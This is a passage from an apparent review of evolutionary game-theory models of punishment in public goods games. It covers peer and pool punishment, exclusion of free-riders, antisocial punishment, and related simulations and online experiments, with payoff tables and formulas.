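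Boyd and colleagues therefore dropped random grouping and assumed that players were slightly more likely than chance to meet their own type. They set relatedness within groups at 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging bands. Punishers could then invade a population of non-punishers at b = 4c if the threshold was between 1 and 3, but they still could not at b = 2c. If each co-player of a rare punisher independently had a 7 per cent chance of being a punisher, the rare punisher would have the three others needed for a threshold of 3 in about one group in nine. Punishers could also invade in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness if cooperation was somewhat more profitable.

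The mixture can be stable among unrelated players, but only if they meet repeatedly, whereas the basic game is between strangers who meet once. In the group with four punishers, a single round leaves each punisher 3.5c worse off. They recover this loss only because the same people keep playing together, remember whether the group punished, and contribute in response.

In a simulation in *When Punishment Pays* (2013), contributing and punishing both spread from zero when defectors reacted to punishment. Contributors settled at about 94 per cent of the population and punishers at about 51 per cent, and both stayed there for at least 10,000 generations. However, a share near one half is weak evidence that selection still favoured punishing once few defectors remained.

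Boyd and colleagues also assume that nobody punishes contributors. According to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), coordinated punishment fails to spread without this assumption.

### Returns that rise with the number of contributors

Some joint efforts become more productive per person as more people take part. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing returns to scale*, use the example of hunters who encircle their prey. If each hunter can guard a fixed length of the circle, twice as many hunters enclose four times the area. In their model the pot is r(n_C + n_P)^a. An exponent a of 1 gives the standard game, and a higher value gives increasing returns. They kept the usual groups of five and synergy factor of 3, with a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3 per punisher.

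In simulations with 100 players, punishers failed to establish themselves at an exponent of 1, began to outdo defectors at about 1.2, and dominated the population at 1.8. The results did not depend on the starting mixture. Ye and colleagues conclude that rising returns solve the second-order problem because the fixed cost of punishing matters less as everyone's payoff grows, until chance can outweigh the cooperators' advantage.

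The payoffs suggest that punishment contributes little to this result. Above an exponent of about 1.21, a player in a group with four other contributors earns more by contributing than by defecting, even without fines. At 1.8, the first contributor in a group recovers only 0.6 of a contribution of 1, but the second recovers about 1.5 and the fifth 3.6. In a very large population without punishers, contributors would do better than defectors once they made up about 12 per cent of the population.

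It is also unclear why punishers should do better than cooperators at such returns. The two earn the same when there are no defectors, and neither needs the fines to keep defectors out. In Ye and colleagues' calculation for rare mutations, cooperators and punishers jointly dominate once the exponent reaches about 1.6. The reproduction rule in that calculation depends only on differences between payoffs, so a general rise in payoffs would not make the cost of punishing matter less. Their model therefore shows that contributing can be stable and, in finite populations, can spread when it starts out rare. It gives much weaker support to the claim that selection favours punishers over cooperators.

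Punishment has more work to do when returns rise gently. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, let the synergy factor increase in a straight line from r₀, when almost nobody contributes, to r₀ + k when everyone does. It depends on the share of contributors either in the whole population or in the player's own group. Without feedback, the minimum share of punishers needed for stable full contribution is the deterrence threshold p* from the sceptical argument. With feedback, it becomes:

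- feedback from the whole population: (n − r₀ − k)/[βn(n − 1)]
- feedback from the group: [n² − nr₀ − k − 2k(n − 1)]/[βn²(n − 1)]

With r₀ = 3, k = 1 and the light fine of 0.2 per punisher, the minimum share of punishers falls from 50 per cent without feedback to 25 per cent with feedback from the whole population and 5 per cent with feedback from the group. Feedback from the whole population has the same effect as a fixed return of 4, because one player cannot noticeably change the population. Feedback from the group lowers the minimum further because each contribution also raises the return on everyone else's. When everyone in the group contributes, each player recovers 96 per cent of their contribution, so fines from a few punishers can cover the remaining 4 per cent. If k exceeds about 1.1, full cooperation is stable without punishers.

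Wang, Chen and Szolnoki conclude that feedback partly relieves the second-order problem. With feedback, a population can lose more of its punishers before defectors can invade, but for any given share of defectors, punishers lose ground to cooperators as fast as in the basic game. Full contribution is stable against defectors, though the mix of cooperators and punishers can drift. Full defection is also always stable, so neither cooperators nor punishers can spread when rare.

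Under very weak selection and rare mutation, punishers can do better than this. Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed the return to vary in any way with the make-up of the group, and found that only the returns in all-cooperator and all-punisher groups affect the long-run shares of the strategies. In a mixed group, contributors and defectors share the same pot. Averaged over all possible populations of two types, both are equally likely to be in such a group, so its return favours neither. Only groups without defectors give contributors an income that defectors cannot share.

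If the return depends only on how many players contribute, selection favours punishment when the return in a full group exceeds

n(N − 1)/(N − n) − (β − γ)Nn(n − 1)/[2(N − n)]

for contributions of 1. With groups of five drawn from 100 players and the light fines of Hintze and Adami, this means a return above about 3.6. With the heavier fines of Hauert and colleagues, punishment is favoured at any return. Cooperators, however, need a return above about 5.2 whatever the fine, the same as in a game without punishment. Punishers are more common than cooperators at every return as long as the fine exceeds its cost.

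These results meet the third sense of "sustained". They differ from Hauert and colleagues' results for the compulsory game because selection is much weaker. Wang and colleagues use a selection strength of 0.01, at which a lone punisher's payoff disadvantage of 1.6 lowers the chance that a defector copies it only from 50 to 49.6 per cent. With a fixed return of 3 and the heavier fines, punishers would make up a little over 40 per cent of the population in the long run, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

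Wang and colleagues also consider returns that are higher for groups of punishers than for groups of cooperators. With the light fines and a return of 3 for cooperators, selection favours punishment if the return for punishers is above about 3.3. The higher return is in effect a reward for punishing. It gives punishers an advantage over cooperators even when there are no defectors, so the two types no longer replace each other by drift alone.

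## The argument for punishment funds and exclusion

Punishers would have an advantage over cooperators, who contribute but do not punish, if cooperators were fined or punishers were rewarded for punishing. But peer punishers cannot identify these second-order free-riders when nobody defects, which is exactly when cooperators spread by drift.

Pool punishment avoids this problem because players pay into a fund before the game, much as taxpayers pay for a police force, and the fund then covers the cost of fining defectors. Everyone can see who has paid, even if nobody defects. Yamagishi used such a fund in experiments in the 1980s, although most later experiments let players punish each other directly.

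### Peer punishers against pool punishers

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, added a fund to the voluntary game. Their public goods game differs slightly from the standard one, because a contributor gets nothing back from their own contribution. The other participants share all of it, so contributing 1 costs the full 1 and not 0.4. Let I be a player's income from other people's contributions, and let n_D, n_W and n_V be the numbers of defectors, peer punishers and pool punishers in the group. The payoffs are:

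- cooperator: I − 1
- defector: I − βn_W − Bn_V
- peer punisher: I − 1 − γn_D
- pool punisher: I − 1 − G
- non-participant: σ

A pool punisher pays G into the fund, and each payment adds B to the fine on every defector. In a second version of the game, anyone who contributes to the pot but not to the fund, including peer punishers, is also fined Bn_V. Sigmund and colleagues used groups of five, a synergy factor of 3 and an outside payoff of 1, and set β, γ, B and G all to 0.7.

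The table shows what a fifth player earns in a group with four pool punishers.

| Fifth player | Fund fines defectors only | Fund fines everyone who has not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cooperator | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Peer punisher | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Non-participant | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the fund fines only defectors, cooperators save 0.7 in every game by not paying into it. Pool punishers are then worse off than peer punishers, who earn as much as cooperators when there are no defectors. If the fund also fines those who have not paid, nobody in this group can earn more than a pool punisher.

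Sigmund and colleagues calculated how often each type prevails when mutations are very rare and players always copy those who earn more. For 100 players, their formulas give the following shares of time, which determine the average payoffs.

| Version of the voluntary game | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Peer punishers | Pool punishers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
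| Peer punishment only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% | – | 1.94 |
| Fund only, fines defectors | 29% | 29% | 29% | – | 14% | 1.04 |
| Fund only, fines all who have not paid | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 1.30 |
| Both, fund fines defectors | 2% | 2% | 1% | 95% | 0.3% | 1.95 |
| Both, fund fines all who have not paid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.30 |

A lone pool punisher among peer punishers pays 0.7 into the fund and gains nothing, so pool punishers do not displace peer punishers directly. But the usual cycle eventually brings the population back to non-participants, and cooperators, peer punishers and pool punishers are then equally likely to take over. If pool punishers take over, the cycle ends, because no single newcomer can do better than them.

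Pool punishers earn less than peer punishers when there is nobody to punish. They must still keep up the fund, so each earns only 1.3, while peer punishers pay nothing and earn 2. Pool punishers win even though the average payoff is then a third lower than when peer punishers prevail. The gain in stability is small in this comparison, since contributors already make up the population 96 per cent of the time with peer punishment alone.

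That comparison favours peer punishment, however, because it assumes that being ready to punish costs nothing. If readiness cost peer punishers even a little in every game, those who always copy higher earners would switch at once to cooperating without punishing. Peer punishers would then dominate the population only 14 per cent of the time, like pool punishers who do not fine second-order free-riders, and the average payoff would fall to about 1.1. The fund would then be better for income as well as stability.

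A common objection to fining second-order free-riders is that somebody must also fine those who fail to impose these fines, and so on. With a fund, a single payment covers the fines on both free-riders and second-order free-riders, so players cannot pay for one without the other. Sigmund and colleagues accept that the additional fines could make the fund cost more. With an outside payoff of 1, the payment could rise from 0.7 to almost 1 before members did better by leaving.

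The fund still depends on people being free to abstain, because abstaining lets the population escape defection. When Sigmund and colleagues made the game compulsory, defectors took over with either kind of punishment. Their model also leaves out how people set up a fund. As real examples, they mention communities that share mountain meadows, irrigation systems or inshore fisheries, and small societies that hire an enforcer. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, argues that ethnographic and historical evidence does not support the claim that people outside the laboratory sustain cooperation through decentralised costly punishment. His argument makes funds a more realistic subject than peer fines, but it doesn't show that funds arose the way the model describes.

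### Why the same rule can enforce anything

The idea of fining those who do not punish is much older than the model with a fund. Boyd and Richerson used it in 1992 to show that a common rule can persist, whatever it prescribes, if people impose heavy enough fines on both those who break it and those who fail to punish.

A player deciding whether to break a rule compares what they would lose by obeying with the fines for disobeying. Neither amount depends on whether the rule benefits others. Suppose a rule requires each member of a group of five to throw away 1, and each member fines anyone who refuses by 1. Everyone who obeys loses 1 per game, but a lone refuser pays four fines and loses 4. All five would be better off without the rule, but none of them gains by being the first to break it.

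Peer punishment can keep such a rule in force only if somebody occasionally breaks it. A fund can do so without any offences, which makes it better at enforcing both harmful and useful rules. Freedom to leave limits this danger, as Fowler found for peer punishment. In Sigmund and colleagues' game, members of a fund that enforced the pointless sacrifice would lose 1.7 per game, while non-participants would earn 1. Such a fund could last if nobody could leave.

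### How many people must pay

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, even a single payer can impose a fine, and the fine grows with each additional payer. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, studied a compulsory game in which the institution can fine no one until at least a share ζ of the group pays. Each payer loses γ if the group falls short of that minimum, and the payers split a fixed total cost if the group reaches it. The institution then fines each defector a total of β, however many people have paid, and each cooperator a fraction α of that amount.

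If everyone pays, the cost is γζ each. With contributions of 1, a very large population of punishers is stable if

γζ < αβ and γζ < β − 1

Under the first condition, paying into the fund costs less than the fine for not paying, which keeps out cooperators who don't pay. Under the second, contributing and paying into the fund together cost less than the fine for defecting, which keeps out defectors. A population of defectors is also always stable, so when both conditions hold there are two possible outcomes, and the starting mixture determines which one occurs.

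In their main example, Ishikawa and Fontanari used groups of 50 that needed at least 10 payers, with γ = 1.5, a fine of 3 for defectors and a fine of 0.6 for cooperators. When everyone pays, the institution costs each person 0.3, so both conditions hold. Without cost sharing, each person would pay 1.5, more than the 0.6 fine for cooperators, so the institution would collapse.

The share of punishers needed at the start depends on who else is in the population. The general formulas below are for very large groups.

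| Other players | Share of punishers needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors only | γζ/(β − 1), or about ζ if γ is below β − 1 | 20% |
| Cooperators only | γζ/(αβ), or about ζ if γ is well below αβ | 50% |

In groups of 10 with a minimum of two payers, punishers need similar shares, 24 per cent against defectors and 51 per cent against cooperators. Cooperators are harder to displace because the fine for them is much lower. If the institution fined them as heavily as defectors, as in the game of Sigmund and colleagues, punishers would need only about 20 per cent against cooperators as well.

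Cooperators can therefore do more damage to the institution than defectors. Ishikawa and Fontanari started two populations with 25 per cent punishers. In one, 10 per cent of players were cooperators and 65 per cent defectors, and the punishers took over. In the other, 30 per cent were cooperators and 45 per cent defectors, and everyone ended up defecting. The cooperators first gained from the defectors' decline and then displaced the punishers. Once too few players paid to keep up the institution, the defectors returned. Between these two starting points, with about 11 per cent cooperators, the outcome depended on chance. In four simulations with 10,000 players, punishers won twice, cooperators once and defectors once.

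Neither condition contains the synergy factor, because contributors in this game receive nothing from their own contributions and all strategies receive the same average income from other people's contributions. The institution is therefore just as stable if the contributions are worthless, in line with Boyd and Richerson's result.

### Paying people to join the fund

A lone punisher among defectors does even worse here than in the basic game, because they pay into an institution that cannot yet act. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) avoids this problem by charging every participant an entrance fee, so nobody can free-ride on the institution. A central authority has a budget of δ per participant for fines and divides the total among the defectors. In a group of five, a lone defector is fined 5δ, but if all five defect,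 each is fined only δ. Contributing costs 1, so both full cooperation and full defection are stable in the compulsory game if δ is between 0.2 and 1.

If people may stay out, cooperation takes over from any starting mixture throughout that range. Defectors leave to avoid the fee and the fines, contributors replace the non-participants, and the fines keep defectors from coming back. But the model assumes an authority that can already collect fees from everyone, so it doesn't explain how people with no obligation to such an authority would come to support one.

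Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, tried to explain this for very large populations. In such populations, rare pool punishers, like rare peer punishers, cannot invade the cycle of cooperators, defectors and non-participants, so letting players abstain is not enough to start pool punishment.

Their solution is a second fund that rewards contributors. Some players, called rewarders, contribute to the pot and also pay into this fund. An outside source adds to their payments, as when a charity's sponsor matches donations, and everyone who contributed to the pot shares the result. Defectors get nothing from the fund, so a lone rewarder among them receives the whole reward. If the rewarder pays 0.5 and the outside source triples it, the rewarder makes a net gain of 1 from the fund and loses only 0.4 by contributing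 to the standard game with a synergy factor of 3. Rewarders can therefore spread among defectors.

Cooperators then exploit the rewarders by sharing the rewards without paying for them, and defectors in turn exploit the cooperators. This produces another cycle, but here rare punishers can begin to spread. Sasaki and colleagues assume that punishers receive a larger share of the rewards than other contributors, which can more than offset their contributions to the punishment fund. As punishers spread, their fines drive out cooperators and defectors. Rewarders pay no fines in the model, but they earn less than punishers and also disappear. The population ends up with only punishers and no reward fund, whether or not participation is optional.

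The punishers no longer need rewards at this stage. For contributions of 1, let the payment to the punishment fund be c₃ and let each payment impose a fine of r₃c₃ on every defector. Punishers can keep out defectors if

1 − r/n < c₃[(n − 1)r₃ − 1]

The total fine must exceed what a defector saves by paying neither the contribution nor c₃. The fines must also make it unprofitable to contribute to the pot without paying into the fund.

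This can produce a stable fund in a population that starts with hardly any punishers, but somebody outside the population has to pay for the rewards. That subsidy, together with the larger share for punishers, covers the cost of punishing while punishers are rare. A government could pay the subsidy for a few years, but it would already have the power to collect taxes and enforce rules. Sasaki and colleagues also do not explain how people first come to regard those who do not pay for punishment as offenders.

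### Excluding free-riders from the share-out

Exclusion can start without an outside subsidy because a contributor who shuts out free-riders gets a larger share of the pot. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* replaces the punisher with an excluder, who contributes and then pays a cost for each free-rider shut out. In the simplest version, exclusion never fails, excluded players get nothing, and the remaining members share the pot equally.

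In the standard game with five players and a synergy factor of 3, an excluder among four defectors contributes 1 and keeps the entire pot of 3. If excluding each defector costs 0.3, the excluder pays 1.2 for all four and ends with 0.8, while the defectors get nothing. A peer punisher who spends the same amount on fines ends at −1.6. For contributions of 1, a lone excluder comes out ahead of defectors whenever the cost per defector is below

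(r − 1)/(n − 1)

which is 0.5 in this example. At higher costs, excluders must already be fairly common before they can spread. With a cost of 0.8, they need to make up more than 37.5 per cent of a population that otherwise consists of defectors.

A player can also do better by excluding defectors than by being an ordinary cooperator. If four contributors share the pot with one defector, each contributor gains 1.4. Removing the defector raises this to 2. If excluding reduces a contributor's payoff by 0.3, that contributor still ends up 0.3 better off. The other three gain the full 0.6, so each contributor would do better if another did the excluding. But cooperators may end up in a group with no excluder, which never happens to excluders. When excluders are scarce, they therefore earn more on average than cooperators, although within any one group they earn no more than the cooperators.

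The share of excluders can therefore recover after a fall, unlike the share of peer punishers. In the example, excluders need to be only about 4.5 per cent of contributors to keep out defectors. Each time a few defectors arrive, the share of excluders rises if it is between 4.5 and 21 per cent and falls if it is above 21 per cent. Occasional defectors thus keep the share near 21 per cent, well above the level at which defectors could take over.

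Exclusion therefore overcomes both the lone punisher's losses and the advantage of cooperators over punishers by making punishment profitable for the punisher. Its success does not refute the argument that the use of costly fines declines.

The result also depends on how exclusion works. If each excluder can remove only one defector, a lone excluder still shares the pot with three others and loses money. Even removing three of the four defectors, at a cost of 0.3 each, would leave the excluder at −0.4. The cost must be lower in larger groups because a lone excluder has more defectors to remove. With the same synergy factor, the limit falls from 0.5 per defector in a group of five to about 0.22 in a group of ten. Exclusion can still work if some attempts fail, but in the group of five, defectors win if fewer than about 4.5 per cent of attempts succeed, however low the cost.

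Sasaki and Uchida also assume that excluders can identify defectors at little or no cost. If excluders had to pay to monitor the group, cooperators would displace them, as they displace peer punishers who pay to be ready to punish. In preliminary simulations, stricter excluders who also excluded cooperators did not solve this problem, since ordinary excluders and cooperators displaced them.

Later models have examined who should exclude and when. *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) summarises earlier work in which individual excluders can do better than exclusion through a fund if the cost of exclusion is low. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) models groups that play for several rounds. In this model, exclusion must come early enough because defectors keep whatever they gained before being excluded.

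Exclusion also requires a benefit that people can withhold, as a state can take away a dangerous driver's licence. It therefore doesn't help with efforts such as defending a village, and neither does the freedom to abstain.

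## Whether the results survive when anyone may punish anyone

In most of the models so far, only contributors punish and only defectors pay fines. In experiments, however, people also punish contributors, and in some societies they do so about as often as they punish free-riders. Theorists left out this antisocial punishment because it looked pointless. If players can fine contributors as well as defectors, punishment may not favour cooperation at all.

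### The missing strategies

In the voluntary game, a player can contribute, defect or stay out, and can then punish or spare each of these three types. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. Hauert and colleagues' voluntary model has four of them: cooperators, defectors, non-participants and contributors who punish only defectors. The compulsory game has eight strategies, and the basic model uses three of them.

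The choice of strategies also affects how common contributors would be by chance alone. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen object that the four-strategy set is biased towards cooperation. Two of its four strategies contribute, so contributors would make up half of the population even if payoffs had no effect. With all 24 strategies, they would make up a third.

In *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed all 24 strategies. They assumed very rare mutations, 100 players and groups of five, and calculated the long-run outcome for 100,000 random sets of payoffs. Returns ranged from 1 to 5, the cost of punishing ranged from 0 to 5, and the fine was up to five times that cost. The table gives the average share of time for each type.

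| Strategies allowed | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, without punishment | 33.7% | 18.4% | 47.9% |
| 4, contributors may punish defectors | 86.8% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| 24, anyone may punish anyone | 33.6% | 29.6% | 36.8% |

With the full set, contributors made up less than half of the population in over 98 per cent of cases. Simulations with mutation rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent gave almost the same averages.

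The heavy fines help explain why the outcomes were so uniform. The average fine was 7.45 per punisher, so a player facing four punishers would lose about 30 times the cost of a contribution. According to Rand and Nowak, such fines let every type protect itself, and drift then determines the outcome. Contributors exceeded 65 per cent only when returns were high and fines were very light, averaging 0.11. But the main result does not require extreme fines. The outcome was close to the average with a return of 3, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.3, as in *Via Freedom to Coercion*.

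### How each type can defend itself

In the four-strategy game, only contributors who punish defectors can stop the cycle of contributing, defecting and staying out. With 24 strategies, defectors who punish non-participants can also stop it, as can non-participants who punish contributors. The table shows what happens to a single newcomer when the return is 3, the outside payoff is 1 and each punisher imposes a fine of 1.

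| Established type | Its payoff | Newcomer | Newcomer's payoff without fines | Newcomer's payoff after four fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors who punish defectors | 2 | Defector | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Defectors who punish non-participants | 0 | Non-participant | 1 | −3 |
| Non-participants who punish contributors | 1 | Contributor | 1 | −3 |

The contributor in the last row has nobody to play with but still pays the fines in Rand and Nowak's model. The result would be similar if fines applied only when a game took place. Two contributors grouped with three such non-participants would each earn 2 from the game and pay three fines, for a net payoff of −1.

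Players who make the same choice but don't punish can still replace any of the three types by drift, and the cycle then resumes. The population therefore spends roughly a third of its time in each state.

Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is self-interested, a way of holding off competitors. The payoffs support this for the strategy but not for the individual who punishes. For example, a non-participant who gives up 0.3 to fine a contributor gains nothing in return, because the outside payoff stays at 1 whatever contributors do. Punishing strategies are common because populations that adopt them last longer.

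Whether selection favours antisocial punishment depends on which strategies are counted. Strategies that punish contributors made up about 40 per cent of the population, and roughly four-fifths of that share were non-participants. Half of the 24 possible strategies punish contributors, so 40 per cent is less than chance would produce. However, twelve of the 24 punish players who make the same choice as themselves, and these almost never survive. Only a third of the remaining twelve punish contributors, so 40 per cent is more than chance would produce if only those twelve are counted.

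### The compulsory game

Rand and Nowak also tested the eight strategies of the compulsory game with 10,000 sets of payoffs. Defectors made up nearly the whole population. Half of them punished contributors and half punished nobody, as expected from drift when there are no contributors to punish.

When selection was weakened to intermediate strengths, contributors who punished defectors became the second most common type, but defectors who punished contributors were always more common. Defection remained more common than cooperation at every strength and for every set of payoffs. This limits Wang and colleagues' result for very weak selection, since no one in their model could punish a contributor.

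Antisocial punishment can also matter when players have fixed neighbours. Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, cite work by Rand and colleagues (2010) in which antisocial punishment could prevent contributors from invading a population of defectors in pairwise games on a grid. But some defectors leave the antisocial punishment to others. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) finds that this second-order free-riding can protect cooperation on a grid if the return is high enough for neighbours to cooperate without punishment.

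### Two online experiments

The 24-strategy model suggests that people who prefer to opt out of a joint effort are the ones who punish contributors. Rand and Nowak tested this in 2010 with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Players in groups of four could each put up to 40 cents into a pot that doubled, or opt out and receive 50 cents. They then played a compulsory version with new partners.

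In the first experiment, 73 people made both decisions. About a third opted out of the voluntary game. They contributed about 20 cents in the compulsory game, while the others contributed about 30 cents. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game. Their average contribution did not differ significantly from the first group's, so playing the voluntary game first does not seem to have changed behaviour.

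The second experiment, with 196 people, added punishment to the compulsory game. A player could pay 4 cents to take 12 cents from someone else, or 8 cents to take 24. Players stated in advance how much they would punish someone at each level of contribution. The quarter who had opted out earlier spent more than other players on punishing people who contributed everything, even after Rand and Nowak allowed for these punishers' own lower contributions. They punished people who contributed nothing about as much as other players did.

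These results fit the prediction but do not test the assumption behind it, because the people who opted out punished as players in a game they had to join, whereas non-participants in the model punish from outside. Rand and Nowak suggest that people bring habits from voluntary situations into the laboratory, but accept that there are other explanations. Later field experiments with voluntary and compulsory games did not find the same pattern. In these experiments, free-riders did most of the antisocial punishing, and people who opted out mostly avoided punishing too.

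### If non-participants stay out of punishment too

In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) questioned whether loners, who stay out of the game, should be able to punish or be punished. If they can do neither, nine strategies remain: four kinds of contributor, four kinds of defector and one loner. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, they report that under strong selection these nine strategies produce as much cooperation as the original four.

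Defectors in the nine-strategy game can still punish contributors, but this no longer helps them because the main threat to them comes from non-participants, whom they cannot punish. Non-participants also cannot punish the contributors who replace them, so the cycle can stop only at contributors who punish defectors.

The restrictions on punishing and on being punished have separate effects. The table gives the shares of time for 100 players with the payoffs of the example, assuming mutations are very rare and players always copy those who earn more.

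| What non-participants can do | Strategies | Contributors | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither punish nor be punished | 9 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Punish, but not be punished | 12 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| Be punished, but not punish | 17 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| Both | 24 | 33% | 33% | 34% |

If participants can punish non-participants, defectors can stop non-participants from replacing them. Non-participants can likewise stop participants from replacing them if they are able to punish. Unless both kinds of punishment are possible, punishment gives contributors an advantage over defectors and non-participants.

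Which version is appropriate depends on what outsiders know and whom they can reach. In García and Traulsen's example of a group hunt, someone who stayed at home did not see which hunters did their share, so they have no basis for punishing some and sparing others. Rand and Nowak's examples of voluntary cooperation include starting a business, sharing a flat and collaborating on research. Outsiders seldom know who does their share in these cases either, so the nine-strategy game is a better fit. In a village where some households join an irrigation scheme and others don't, everyone may be able to watch and harass everyone else, so the full set is more realistic.

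Non-participants could do without this knowledge by punishing everyone who takes part, but this would rarely help them. To replace a population of defectors, the first non-participant to do so would have to fine four defectors per game, at a cost of 1.2, and would end with a payoff of −0.2, while most defectors earned 0. If non-participants could punish only in this way, and nobody could punish them, contributors would still make up the population about 95 per cent of the time.

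### When antisocial punishers keep appearing

Traulsen and colleagues found that frequent mutation can sustain cooperation in the compulsory game by continually introducing punishers. Hauser and colleagues showed that mutation also introduces players who punish contributors, and that the two effects cancel out.

If players choose their strategies almost entirely at random, all eight strategies of the compulsory game are about equally common, so half of the population punishes defectors and half punishes contributors. In a group of five with a fine of 1 per punisher, contributors and defectors both expect to lose 2 in fines. Defectors still come out ahead by 0.4, the net cost of contributing at a return of 3. If players can only be cooperators, defectors or punishers, again in about equal numbers, defectors expect fines of 1.33 and contributors expect none.

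More generally, let q_D be the share of players who punish defectors and q_C the share who punish contributors. For two players with the same punishing habits, contributing pays better than defecting if

(n − 1)β(q_D − q_C) > 1 − r/n

This is the deterrence threshold from the sceptical argument, except that it applies to the share of players who punish defectors minus the share who punish contributors, rather than to the share of punishers. In the example, that difference must be at least 10 percentage points. With Hintze and Adami's lighter fines, it must be at least 50 points.

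In simulations with mutation rates of 1 per cent or more, selection never favoured cooperation when all punishing strategies were possible, whether or not players could abstain. This also held for selection strengths from 0.1 to 10 at a fairly high mutation rate.

Exempting non-participants from punishment does not help cooperation when mutation is frequent. If all nine strategies are equally common, a participant expects to lose about 1.8 from being punished and 0.5 from punishing others, while a non-participant avoids both losses. Punishment then makes staying out more attractive and reduces cooperation. García and Traulsen's reply to Rand and Nowak therefore holds only when mutations are rare enough, and Hauser and colleagues do not establish how rare that is.

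The cancellation also requires mutation to produce both kinds of punisher equally often, but people may not experiment so evenly. In Rand and Nowak's second experiment, players spent on average about 2.5 cents on punishing someone who contributed nothing and 1.4 cents on punishing someone who contributed everything. An imbalance like this would leave some deterrent effect. Uneven experimentation can also work against cooperation. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen found that even with the original four strategies, a population could spend most of its time outside the game if non-participants rarely tried joining it.

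Antisocial punishment would also change Hintze and Adami's results. In their simulations, defectors could punish other defectors, but nobody could punish contributors. If players could do both, the critical synergy would be

r = (k + 1)[1 − β(q_D − q_C)]

where β is again the fine from a whole group. When nearly everyone defects, punishing contributors costs almost nothing and punishing defectors is expensive, so q_C would probably exceed q_D. Cooperation would then need a return above the group size to get started. Once contributors were common, the costs would be reversed and punishment would protect them. Antisocial punishment would thus make cooperation harder to start, but not necessarily harder to keep.

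### Whether players can see the punishers

*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) studied antisocial punishment through funds. Players can support a fund that fines defectors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. Each supporter pays 0.7 and adds 1.5 to the fine. As in the model of Sigmund and colleagues, groups have five members, the return is 3 and contributors get nothing back from their own contributions. Neither fund fines players for failing to support it.

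If players cannot see which funds exist, they have nine strategies, including staying out. Adding antisocial funds to this game reduced cooperation by about 6 percentage points. García and Traulsen call this a collapse, which seems too strong. Antisocial funds never became common, because their supporters keep paying 0.7 even when there are no contributors to fine, so defectors who don't pay replace them.

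The outcome changes if players see the funds before deciding whether to contribute. They can then choose a separate response to each of four situations: no fund, either fund alone, or both. Together with the four choices about support, this gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64 strategies, plus staying out. In simulations with 50 players, the population was usually a mixture of opportunists and a minority who supported the fund against defectors. The opportunists supported neither fund and contributed only when they saw a fund against defectors.

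A supporter in this mixture earns r − 1 − γ, or 1.3, because everyone in the group contributes. An opportunist earns r − 1, or 2, if at least one co-player supports the fund, and nothing otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, the two types earn the same when

x = [γ/(r − 1)]^(1/(n − 1))

With these payoffs x, the share of players who do not support the fund, is 77 per cent. The other 23 per cent are enough to bring about cooperation in 73 per cent of groups.

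This removes both of the punisher's usual problems. When a lone supporter joins a group of opportunists, everyone contributes instead of no one, and the supporter earns 1.3 while players in other groups earn nothing. Supporters can therefore spread when rare. If they become too common, opportunists earn more than they do, so the population returns to the same mixture. Support for the fund is no more common than expected by chance, since 16 of the 65 strategies support only that fund, but selection rather than mutation keeps it at this level.

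Antisocial punishers cannot invade the mixture, because defecting would save them a contribution of 1 but incur at least 1.5 in fines whenever a fund against defectors was present. Cooperation also no longer depends on players being free to opt out of the game. In a population of defectors without funds, opportunists, who would contribute if they saw a fund, earn the same as players who would never contribute. Opportunists can therefore spread by drift, and supporters can then invade.

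This mixture needs a visible fund that even one supporter can set up, with a fine larger than the cost of contributing. If a fund needs two supporters, the share of supporters rises to about 43 per cent and the fund exists in about 72 per cent of groups. García and Traulsen also assume that funds work as intended, without corruption. Their result does not show that punishment can be sustained in the basic game of anonymous peer punishment, where players learn who punishes only after they have decided whether to contribute.

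### Funds that also fine those who don't pay

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, reports that punishment can evolve under random mixing despite antisocial punishment, without voluntary participation or visible funds. The model has four strategies, since contributors and defectors can each pay or not pay into a punishment fund. The contributors' fund punishes defectors, and the defectors' fund punishes contributors. Each fund also fines players on its own side who do not pay into it.

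Payments to a fund are multiplied by ρ, and the total is divided as fines among the people the fund punishes. Suppose ρ is 5, each payment is 1, and half of the money goes to fining defectors and half to fining contributors who don't pay into the fund. In a group of nine with eight contributors who pay, a single defector loses 20, and so would a single contributor who did not pay. Either would save less than 2 by not paying. The fund against defectors therefore deters both kinds of free-rider, and drift undermines it less easily than it undermines peer punishment.

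The simulations used 10,000 players and began with equal numbers of all four strategies. When ρ was high, defectors who punished took over at low returns to the public good, and contributors who punished took over at higher returns, including some below the group size. When ρ was low, neither kind of punishment evolved. Punishment also failed if too little or almost all of the money went towards fining those who did not pay.

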